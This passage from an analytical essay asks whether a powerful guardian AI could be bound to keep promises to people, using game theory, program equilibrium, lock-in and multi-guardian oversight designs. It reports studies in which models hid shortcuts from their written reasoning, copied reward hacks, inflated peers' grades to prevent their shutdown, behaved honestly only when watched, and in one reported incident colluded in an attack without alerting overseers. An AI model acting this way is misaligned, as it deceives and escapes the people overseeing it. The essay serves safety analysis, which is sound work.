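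For this to continue, the share of resources people need has to shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows. Mohseni doubts that it will, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. If their share could never fall below 0.02, the minimum would be 0.76 at a capability of 100 and 0.97 at 1,000. Needing only a small share also wouldn't protect people from an AI that does not care about them at all, because it would have no reason to give up even 0.002 of the resources for nothing.

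### Would people always have something to offer?

People may remain useful to the AI. Economists have suggested that new tasks for people could keep appearing, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people have a lasting advantage because they care about other people. If these arguments are right, the AI's independence may never get close to 1, and some exchange between the AI and people could continue.

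A guardian AI might need people in ways that a factory would not, because many violations happen in private and it might rely on victims and witnesses to report them. This would give people some leverage if they could agree to stop reporting. But secret police also rely on informers without respecting their rights, and better surveillance could make witnesses less necessary.

A guardian that wanted to protect people would also need people to protect. The people could use this need as leverage only by threatening to harm themselves, as a prisoner does on hunger strike. A hunger strike puts pressure on a jailer only if he minds whether the prisoner dies. Similarly, the people's leverage would come from the guardian's alignment, so it could not replace that alignment.

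Very unequal partners sometimes stay together. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from bacteria and have lived in their hosts for a very long time. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Few people would want to survive as livestock do, and a weaker partner that is no longer needed may disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

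### Does a law only move the problem to its enforcer?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should rely more on laws that all parties accept than on an AI's values. They could then live on income from their property, even if no one needed their work. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce such laws after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces them, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the first AI restrains itself, he counts that as a form of alignment. He concludes that binding institutions only move the question of alignment to the enforcer.

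*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two parties in a way that both can verify. Suppose people and a guardian AI each leave a deposit with a treaty bot, which gives the guardian's deposit to the people if the guardian breaks the agreement. The bot only has to recognise a breach and make the payment, and people may find it easier to check that it will do this than to check that it cares about their welfare.

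So the enforcer needs to be reliable, but it need not be aligned in Mohseni's sense of giving weight to people's payoff. In Weingast's game, the two groups restrained a ruler even though each looked after only itself. Institutions can therefore make the problem easier rather than just pass it along, because they can require something narrower and easier to meet than general benevolence.

A deposit binds the guardian only if the guardian values it more than what it could gain by breaking the agreement, and cannot take it back. A treaty bot that had to overpower the guardian would need to be stronger than it, and people would have to trust the bot with everything they had feared to entrust to the guardian. Mohseni's claim holds up well here, as does Hobbes's warning that a judge with power to punish the sovereign becomes a new sovereign.

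His claim about restraints inside the AI seems too broad. A guardian that could not unlock its own weapons could not fire them at people, even if it cared nothing for those people. Calling such a lock a form of alignment hides its advantage, which is that people could rely on it without knowing what the guardian wanted, as long as they knew the guardian could not remove it.

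## Could a guardian AI be bound by how it is built?

Hobbes and most later theorists took a ruler's motives as given. They assumed he would break his word whenever he benefited from doing so, so they looked for something outside him that would remove the benefit, such as a rebellion or a ruined harvest. People who build an AI can influence its motives and abilities, so they might be able to build the restraint into it.

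In the grain example, the ruler gets 10 by keeping his promise and 30 by breaking it, so a fine of more than 20 would deter him. Remorse could also deter him. If breaking his word felt as bad to him as losing 25 units, robbing the subject would be worth only 5, and he would keep his promise even with no one above him to collect a fine.

A large enough gain can outweigh remorse of a fixed size, though. If the harvest were 300 and the ruler's agreed share were 100, he would gain 200 by taking everything, and remorse worth 25 would not stop him. A guardian AI could gain far more than the ruler by breaking its word. Its builders would therefore want it to have an aversion to breaking its word that grew with the stakes, or a rule that it followed without weighing the gains from breaking it.

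The builders could also try to make the guardian unable to break its promises. It needs force to do its job, so a lock that stopped it from ever using its weapons would make it useless. The lock would have to let it fire on a kidnapper but not on his victim, so either the lock would need to distinguish between them or someone else would have to decide when to release it. The builders could more easily rule out actions that a guardian never needs to take, such as deleting the record of its own orders.

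An aversion or a lock might make the guardian keep its word. But people would have no good reason to rely on the guardian unless they could tell that the aversion or lock was there and would last.

### The advantage of blushing

The economist Robert Frank thought human emotions partly solve this problem. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considered whether a selfish person who could choose his own tastes would give himself a conscience. A blush may expose a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need trust. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, guilt can stop a person from cheating when he would gain by it, and anger can make him punish a cheat even when doing so leaves him worse off.

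Suppose, as before, that four rulers in ten are decent and the subject cannot tell which kind she has, so investing her 10 units brings her only 8 on average. Now suppose she can ask the ruler whether he means to keep his promise, and 80 percent of dishonest rulers blush when they answer. Of every 100 rulers, 40 decent ones and 12 dishonest ones do not blush. If hers does not blush, the chance that he is decent is 40 in 52 and investing brings her about 15 units on average, so she invests, and decent rulers can now collect their tax.

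In this example, she would still invest if the blush were less reliable, as long as slightly more than a third of dishonest rulers blushed. But if they learn to control their faces and only a fifth blush, investing is worth about 9, so she keeps her grain. Frank's solution therefore needs a sign that liars cannot easily suppress.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object that emotions cannot commit people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They think emotions can do so only in assurance games, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other will. The dispute is partly about how to describe the game. Once a ruler feels remorse worth 25, he no longer gains by cheating, but he still has to convince the subject of that.

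A guardian might also need something like anger. The armed ruler in Aldashev and Zanarone's model does not punish an employer who cheats if jailing him costs too much. A guardian that hated to leave violations unpunished would not have this weakness, but anger is also dangerous. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recalls that Frank opened his book with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers were taking revenge, and they only brought revenge on themselves.

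### Programs that can read each other

Other machines, and perhaps people, can read an AI's program. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how this could replace an enforcer. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 2 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other does, each programmer is better off refusing, so both refuse and get 1.

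Now suppose each submits a program to decide for him, and the programs can read each other first. Both submit the same program, which shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise refuses. The programs match, so both share and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer had submitted a program that always refuses, the programs would not have matched, the other would have refused too, and he would have got 1. Neither programmer can gain by switching programs, even though they meet only once and no court can punish them.

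Tennenholtz proved that readable programs can support any possible outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold it down. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, if one side always shares and the other shares only six times in ten, they average 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. The bargain still holds, because a side that switches programs gets at most 1.

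Matching texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs, which doesn't change what it does, is enough to stop the other from cooperating. A program could instead simulate its opponent to find out what it will do. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

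*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will share with it. It shares if it finds one and refuses otherwise.

Each of two FairBots seems to be waiting for the other, so it is not obvious what they will do. Let *A* be the statement that the first shares with the second, and *B* the statement that the second shares with the first. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and share, so *B* is true. Likewise, if *B* is provable, *A* is true. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would prove each statement, so if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.

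The last step uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove "*A* and *B*", both FairBots find the proof, and both share. This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages, and even if the FairBots search for only a limited time, as long as the limit is high enough.

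FairBot never shares with a program that refuses it, provided its logic proves only true statements. But it also shares with a program that shares with everyone, even though it could get 3 by refusing. Barasz and colleagues considered this a defect, so they designed PrudentBot, which also checks that the other program would refuse a program that always refuses.

| First program | Second program | First gets | Second gets |
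|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Always refuses | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | FairBot, written differently | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | Always shares | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Always shares | 3 | 0 |

PrudentBot cooperates with programs that can check what it will do, and exploits a program that always cooperates. People who handed power to a guardian they couldn't check would be in the same position as the program that always cooperates.

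These results require each side to understand the other well enough to predict what it will do. They also require that the program that acts be the one the other side read. Tennenholtz's programmers cannot swap programs after they have been read, but a guardian that could rewrite itself might.

### How closely would people have to read the guardian?

People have no programs for the guardian to read. This does not matter in the grain example, because the subject acts first and the ruler can see what she has done, so only she needs to read the other's program.

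Suppose a selfish ruler can choose between an honest program that takes 10 units of a 30-unit harvest and a dishonest one that takes all 30. His subject inspects the program and invests unless she finds something wrong. She never mistakes an honest program for a dishonest one, and she recognises a dishonest one with probability *d*. The honest program brings the ruler 10 units, and the dishonest one brings him 30 × (1 − *d*) on average. He therefore chooses the honest program if *d* is greater than two thirds and the dishonest one if *d* is less.

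In general, if keeping the promise is worth *K* and breaking it is worth *B*, honesty pays when

*d* > 1 − *K*/*B*.

If breaking the promise would bring the ruler 1,000 instead of 30, the subject would have to recognise 99 percent of dishonest programs. A guardian AI that broke its word might gain control of nearly everything people have, so inspection would have to be almost perfect to give a selfish builder or a selfish AI a reason to choose honesty. Inspection could be less accurate if most builders were honest for other reasons, as in the example of the blushing rulers.

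### Would an AI keep a promise it made when it was weak?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, and Nate Soares think people are nowhere near being able to read an AI this well. They argue this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that does not care about people and that people could still shut down. It promises that, if people let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future they would love. Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to refuse the offer.

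Yudkowsky and Soares argue first that the AI would have no sense of honour. People keep some promises even when they would gain by breaking them, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is an accident of evolution. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, so natural selection more easily produced a general distaste for cheating than a precise sense of when honesty was worthwhile. They think an AI's training would be unlikely to produce the same distaste. Even among humans, honour often fails when one side is much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans and took their land.

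This is a good reason not to assume that an AI has a human-like conscience, but it does not show that such an AI is impossible to build. Unlike evolution, an AI's builders could deliberately aim for honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training for honesty would produce some strange substitute for it. For example, an AI that learned never to break a promise might make only vague ones, such as to respect rights "as far as security allows". They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if trained to talk like honourable people, but expect this to fail in a superintelligence. Their prediction rests on an analogy with evolution, and no one has yet been able to test it.

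They also argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because no one could punish it for breaking it. This fits what happens to an enforcer's self-interest once it no longer needs the people it protects. But the argument matters only if the AI has no other reason to keep its promise. A ruler does not need the threat of punishment if his remorse would outweigh what he gained by stealing the harvest. A guardian needs no reason at all if it cannot remove the constraint that holds it to its promise.

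Their last argument is that even if the AI could bind itself, people would not know whether it had done so or was lying. The AI might also be sincere but wrong about what it would want once it became far more intelligent. It could offer people tools for checking its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked. If it helped build safeguards, it might be clever enough to leave itself a way around them.

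Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. A buyer who cannot tell which kind it is should buy only if she thinks it is more than 80 percent likely to work. If half the cars are broken, she should not buy, so even a salesman with a working car loses the sale. They add that a clever salesman would sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to people who could not tell the difference, which is roughly how PrudentBot behaves.

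This argument is the strongest, but it is about what people know, not what an AI can do. It shows that people have no good reason to rely on the AI's promise until they understand AI much better, not that the AI will break that promise. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such understanding is possible in theory. With it, people could turn away any AI that would later cheat them, so an AI that wanted to grow would have a reason to be one that kept its word.

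In their view, people's inability to tell whether an AI will keep its promise also makes AIs less honest, because an AI gains nothing by binding itself if people would release it anyway. This follows if the AI chooses its motives to get the best deal. An AI that got its motives from training might keep its promise even though no one could know that it would, like the decent ruler whose subject would not invest.

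People may not need to understand the whole of an AI's mind either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we know of no theorem that could be proved about an AI in an unpredictable world and would also guarantee that the AI will be good for everyone. But a guardian's promise could be much narrower than a promise to be good for everyone. Instead of checking its motives, people could check the lock on its weapons, though they would also have to consider whether it could steal the key or build other weapons.

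### What an AI leaves out of its reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is risky to rely on that reasoning to find out whether a model intends to keep its word. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows why. The model could sometimes score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, and the training accidentally penalised it for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning.

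The model mentioned shortcuts 61 percent less often, but it kept taking them. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end, and someone relying on its written reasoning would have missed those shortcuts.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common during the run. If shortcuts increased by the same percentage, there were about 46 shortcuts the model didn't mention at the end for every 11 at the start. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

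This was a small run, and Google did not use it to make any of its released models. Taking shortcuts on a training task is also much less serious than betraying people who have handed over power, and the model need not have meant to deceive anyone. But the training removed signs of the shortcuts from the model's written reasoning without stopping the shortcuts, much as practice can remove the signs of lying from a person's face. A developer who penalised a guardian for writing that it might break its promises could end up with a guardian that stopped writing this but still broke its promises. Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

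Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at this than any current model, and that no one knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet. A guardian's assurances would likewise be weak evidence, since people might not yet have the test that would expose false ones.

### Terms that could last a million years

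If people could build a guardian with the right terms, those terms might last far longer than any human promise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make this technically possible. It could preserve detailed statements of almost any set of values without error, and institutions run by such AI could competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

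Human institutions do not last nearly as long. Finnveden and colleagues discuss past causes of instability, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. A ruler who keeps his promises will eventually die, and his heir may not feel bound by them, whereas an AI need not age or leave an heir.

Copying makes it almost trivial to preserve a text. Suppose each copy of a guardian's terms has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a year, and the guardian restores all the copies to the majority version every year. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is less than 1 in two billion. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and copying gives no protection against someone who alters every copy at once.

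Like Hobbes's crafty interpreter, a guardian could preserve the exact wording of its promise and still disobey it by reading the words in a new way. Its builders could reduce this danger by storing a copy of the original guardian and asking that copy how it would read the terms. This would help only if the original had understood them properly.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could hold an institution to almost any set of values, but that does not tell people how to make sure it holds to the values they chose. If people misjudged their guardian's aims, it might pursue the wrong ones just as reliably for a million years. So the case for lock-in is a good answer to the claim that nothing could bind a sovereign machine, but it does not help people recognise a machine that is bound to keep its promises to them.

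Making a guardian AI's commitment more durable also makes mistakes in its terms more harmful. If the terms have a 5 percent chance of changing in any year, they last 20 years on average, whether they are good or bad. If the chance is one in a million, they last a million years on average. A more durable commitment is better for people only if the terms are right or if the procedure for changing them removes bad terms more readily than good ones.

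People have often been confident about terms that later generations found appalling. If Americans in 1800 had built a guardian to enforce their constitution forever, it would have protected slavery, and no later majority or civil war could have ended slavery. Builders could limit the damage by fixing only a few narrow prohibitions, such as never killing prisoners, and leaving other matters open. People are less likely to regret such prohibitions than a complete list of rights, but the prohibitions would protect them against much less.

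## Would several guardian AIs keep one another honest?

If people build a single guardian AI and get it wrong, they may have no way to stop it. They could instead build several, under different organisations, and make each strong enough to resist the others. None would then be sovereign, because each would have equals able to punish it.

In the earlier example, a guardian needed a strength of 200 to stop the worst violators, while everyone else together had only 120 and could not check it. Suppose there are three guardians with a strength of 200 each. If one turns on people, the other two can oppose it with a combined strength of 400, so the check no longer depends on human strength.

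If one guardian seized people's resources, the other two might act against it even if they cared nothing for people, because it could use those resources to grow and would soon threaten them. Crown and Parliament restrained each other for decades without either being especially virtuous. Rivalry might also make guardians treat people better if people could move their work to a rival's area, as in Thompson's example. But if all three guardians joined forces, people would face a combined strength of 600.

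### One protection agency or many?

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered a similar arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a country with no government, where people pay competing agencies to protect them and settle their disputes. Sooner or later, two agencies will reach opposite verdicts in a quarrel between their clients. If one agency usually wins the resulting fights, the loser's clients will switch to it. If each wins near its own base, people will move or switch until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court. Nozick argued that in all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement.

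He argues that the second-best protection agency may not be able to protect its clients from the best one, whereas the second-best car can still get its owner to work. A small advantage therefore attracts clients, which makes the advantage larger.

Guardian AIs might not have paying clients, but a small advantage could still grow. Suppose three guardians start out equally strong. Two of them grow 10 percent stronger each month, and the third, which is slightly better at improving itself, grows 12 percent stronger. In a little over three years, the third will be stronger than the other two combined. The other two may foresee this and attack early, for the reason Fearon gave, or insist that the third slow down.

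Nozick's argument does not show that one guardian must end up ruling the world. The world has nearly 200 states and no government above them, partly because distant countries are hard to conquer and run. A guardian might find this less difficult than a king would, since it could send copies of itself instead of governors who might rebel. It would still have to capture computers and power stations, which its rivals could defend. But if each guardian kept to its own territory, the people there would have a single guardian over them, and the others would help them only if they were willing to intervene abroad.

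A common court would be better for people. If the guardians punished any one of them that defied the court, there would be one system of law, as Nozick argued, but no single strongest enforcer, and the guardians could still check one another. So his argument seriously threatens the plan only if small advantages grow or if the guardians use their common system against people.

### A bargain that leaves people out

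In the 1990s, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that if protection agencies can agree on a common court and punish any agency that ignores it, they can also agree to act as a cartel.

Suppose that everything people own is worth 90 to three selfish guardians, who could take it and get 30 each. If one tried to take 60, the other two could punish it. The guardians' power to punish one another, which could have helped them protect people, would therefore help them rob people together. If one guardian refused to join in, it would have a strength of 320 even with the people's help, against 400 for the other two, so people would need at least two of the three guardians to be trustworthy.

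AIs may be better than companies at making such bargains. Two FairBots can cooperate without a court because each can prove that the other will cooperate. If only the guardians can read one another's programs, they can believe one another's promises, but people still cannot believe any guardian's promises.

The guardians could also merge. Suppose two equal guardians have 100 units to divide, and a war would destroy a tenth of them. Each can expect 45 units from fighting, or 50 if they instead build a joint successor that gives their goals equal weight. Human rivals seldom trust each other enough to do this, but two AIs might both inspect the successor before handing power to it. People would then be back under one guardian. This would matter less if both original guardians had been well aligned, but people built several because they could not be sure of that.

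### Copies of the same mistake

Suppose there are three guardians, each with a 10 percent chance of turning on people. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least two will do so is only 2.8 percent. If the three are copies of one model with the same flaw, they will probably all turn on people or all stay loyal, so that chance is close to 10 percent and the extra guardians provide almost no protection.

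Copies of one model would also be cheaper than guardians with separate designs, because developers can spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of copies, as Hammond and colleagues point out. They also list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk. Even guardians with separate designs might share flaws if their developers trained them on similar data in similar ways. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs under one developer, may bargain as a single party. Anyone planning for several guardians should therefore count the independent designs rather than the machines.

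### When the monitors go bad

Guardians that start out trustworthy may not stay that way, because people and AIs will copy, modify and replace them. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share *x* and keep 1 − *x*. A misaligned variant leaves people nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and take a fraction *σ* of its resources, so it keeps 1 − *σq* on average. Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction, *σq*, is smaller than *x*.

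Suppose aligned variants leave people a fifth of their resources, monitors catch 80 percent of misaligned variants, and each one caught loses half of its resources. The expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Aligned variants keep 0.8 of their resources and misaligned ones keep 0.6 on average, so the misaligned ones die out.

But suppose the monitors come from the population they are monitoring. Mohseni assumes that the chance of detection then falls in proportion to the number of monitors that are themselves misaligned. If a fraction *z* of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection is *q*(1 − *z*), where *q* is now the chance when almost everyone is aligned. The two kinds of variant grow equally fast when *σq*(1 − *z*) = *x*, so the tipping point is

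*z* = 1 − *x*/(*σq*).

With the same numbers, this is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or one half.

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Aligned variants keep | Misaligned variants keep | What happens to the misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Falls |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Falls |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Rises |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Rises |

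Monitors from outside the population would still catch 80 percent of misaligned variants when 90 percent of the population was misaligned, and the misaligned share would fall. Mohseni therefore advises choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch.

Generous guardians are easier to displace. If aligned variants left people 0.3 instead of 0.2, the tipping point would fall from a half to a quarter. It would also fall if the monitors caught fewer offenders, which Mohseni expects to happen as AIs become more capable. In one of his simulations, AI gradually became more capable and independent of people. The average person became worse off than before AI three quarters of the way through this change if the mix of variants was fixed, but less than a third of the way through if misaligned variants could spread quickly.

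The exact tipping point depends on the assumption that misaligned monitors never help catch one another. Selfish guardians might be eager to report a rival if they could share its resources, as Weingast's groups defend each other for selfish reasons. Detection would then fall more slowly. But Mohseni's monitors can always take an offender's resources, whereas a real guardian might fight to keep them.

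A single good guardian may not be enough to protect people. Mohseni also considers several AIs that care about people to different degrees, with no monitors to punish the selfish ones. An AI that gives resources to people grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, so its share of the resources shrinks. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI, and perhaps worse off.

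### How cheating spreads

AIs may also copy bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents could submit honest code that failed or report that the task was impossible. The instructions forbade code designed just to pass the test.

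Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and left out the labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most of the cheating neighbours had made their own decision to cheat, so the experiments where Vaid controlled what each agent saw are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

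Other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for other tasks. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by other researchers.

That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), found that even agents built on small open models could lead stronger closed ones to cheat. A weak guardian might therefore lead a strong one to cheat. The study also found that cheating could bias a system towards giving more tasks to the cheaters. This resembles Mohseni's selection process, because the cheaters gain influence.

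These results show that testing each guardian alone could be badly misleading, since the same model behaved well alone and cheated almost every time when it was among agents that cheated. They don't show that a guardian would learn tyranny from other guardians. Vaid's agents were writing code, not protecting anyone, and they could pass the test only by cheating. They may have copied a cheat partly because it showed them how to do it. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

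In an experiment closer to the guardians' situation, Vaid had a GPT-5.6 Luna agent review the work of other agents running on the same model. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not stop it from recognising violations. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of them.

Rejection in that experiment was only a label, and real punishment might deter more. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheater had been penalised. Early warnings worked better. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the check had already accepted. Guardians that tolerated a first violation might find the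 next one much harder to prevent.

### Would one guardian report another?

A guardian that notices a violation may still hide it. Researchers at two Californian universities use the term *peer-preservation* for an AI's efforts to save another AI from shutdown. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports that all eight models they tested did this in some cases, though no one had told them to.

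*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiments. In some, a model had to grade another model's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the other model's shutdown. Some models inflated the score, and some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. A guardian that refused openly would at least let people know they needed another inspector.

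The researchers do not know why the models did this. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, confirmed that models protected others more after working well with them, but could not confirm how large the effect was. It also found that models protected a human colleague from being fired about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. But a guardian's inspection reports can be false whether it acts from loyalty or pity, so this finding does little to make them more trustworthy.

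One large case also occurred outside these experiments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test began working together without permission, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. The agents sometimes restrained one another, but they did not use this influence to stop the attack. In one exchange, an agent suggested contacting a real person and gave up the idea when another objected.

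People could give guardians a reason to report one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests paying an AI a bounty if it reports collusion and an overseer confirms the report. If each guardian would get 30 from robbing people together, as before, a bounty of 40 would make it worthwhile for one of them to report the plan instead. The others would then have to worry about an informer before agreeing to a plan. If a guardian would lose 100 when someone exposed it, even a 31 percent chance of exposure would mean that joining the plan lost it more than it gained on average.

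The same proposal includes AIs that only watch for collusion and have no stake in what the others are competing for. This resembles Mohseni's advice to bring monitors in from outside. But an overseer has to check each report, because a guardian could invent a plot to collect the bounty or weaken a rival. The overseer also needs enough power to pay the informer and punish the others. If the colluding guardians are stronger than everyone else together, no one can enforce the promise of a bounty.

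## If people can correct or switch off the guardian, who binds those people?

Anyone who oversees several guardians needs the power to correct or shut down one that misbehaves. People would want the same power over a single guardian, because they could easily make a mistake in its terms. But whoever holds this power could order the guardian to ignore their own crimes or arrest their opponents, so the guardian is only as trustworthy as they are. Hobbes would have called these people the real sovereign and asked what could bind them. Making the guardian impossible to change would prevent this misuse, but it would also prevent anyone from fixing the guardian.

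### One controller or three?

Suppose the guardian's terms have a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error, and each controller has a 20 percent chance of being dishonest. Honest controllers correct a serious error if they can, while dishonest ones turn the guardian against people if they can and otherwise block any correction.

| Who can change the guardian | Chance of abuse | Chance that an error remains | Total |
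|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| One controller | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Any two of three controllers | 10.4% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Three controllers, all agreeing | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.6% |

With these numbers, a single controller is worse than none. Requiring three to agree works best, although one dishonest controller can then block the correction of an error. As with several guardians, most of this protection disappears if the controllers are not independent, for example if all three owe their jobs to the same president.

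People could also set different rules for different powers. They might let any one controller switch the guardian off but require all three to agree to change its aims, because switching it off usually does less harm than turning it against people. But a violator could then get the guardian switched off by bribing or threatening only one controller.

### A country that could trample its rivals

The controller might be a government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest imagine that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against every rival indefinitely. They are not sure this is possible, but rivals might fear it anyway. Their worst fear would be that the United States would destroy them as independent countries, which Patell and Guest call trampling. Rivals might go to war early to prevent this, for the reason Fearon and Powell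 gave.

A government can try to make its promise of restraint believable by backing it with a costly signal. Patell and Guest follow the political scientist Quek, who distinguished four kinds.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base to defend an ally |
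| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the money by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party |

Sunk costs and installment costs are nearly useless here as signals of restraint. Suppose avoiding a war now is worth 20 to the United States, and trampling its rivals later would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also let it trample its rivals later. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so seeing the United States pay gives rivals no evidence of restraint.

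The other two signals can work, because the government loses something only if it breaks its promise. That loss must exceed 100 to deter an aggressive government. The fine on the ruler in the grain example had to meet the same condition, and the difficulty is again the size of the gain. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the country profited. Other countries could normally punish the United States in later dealings, but a dominant country might no longer care how they treated it. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and the United States might be able to take it back by force.

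Patell and Guest suggest depositing computer chips instead of money. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone, so the United States would have to strike the host at the same time as any rival it attacked. This is harder than striking the rival alone, but an overwhelming advantage might make it possible.

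A president who sincerely promises restraint may also be out of office when the advantage arrives, or may change his mind once he has it. Suppose a rival would lose 20 by fighting now and 100 if the United States trampled it later. The rival will wait only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 20 percent. If each new administration has a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent after two changes and 27 percent after three. People would likewise have to trust both a guardian's controllers and their successors.

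### Making betrayal impossible

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for an action that makes it impossible, or nearly impossible, for the United States to trample its rivals later. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that can't design new kinds of weapons, or that refuse to design them even when the government tells them to.

Developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that every system they knew about had the right limits and that the United States had no secret systems without those limits. Checking for secret systems might require tracking much of the country's computing power. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people used to build them.

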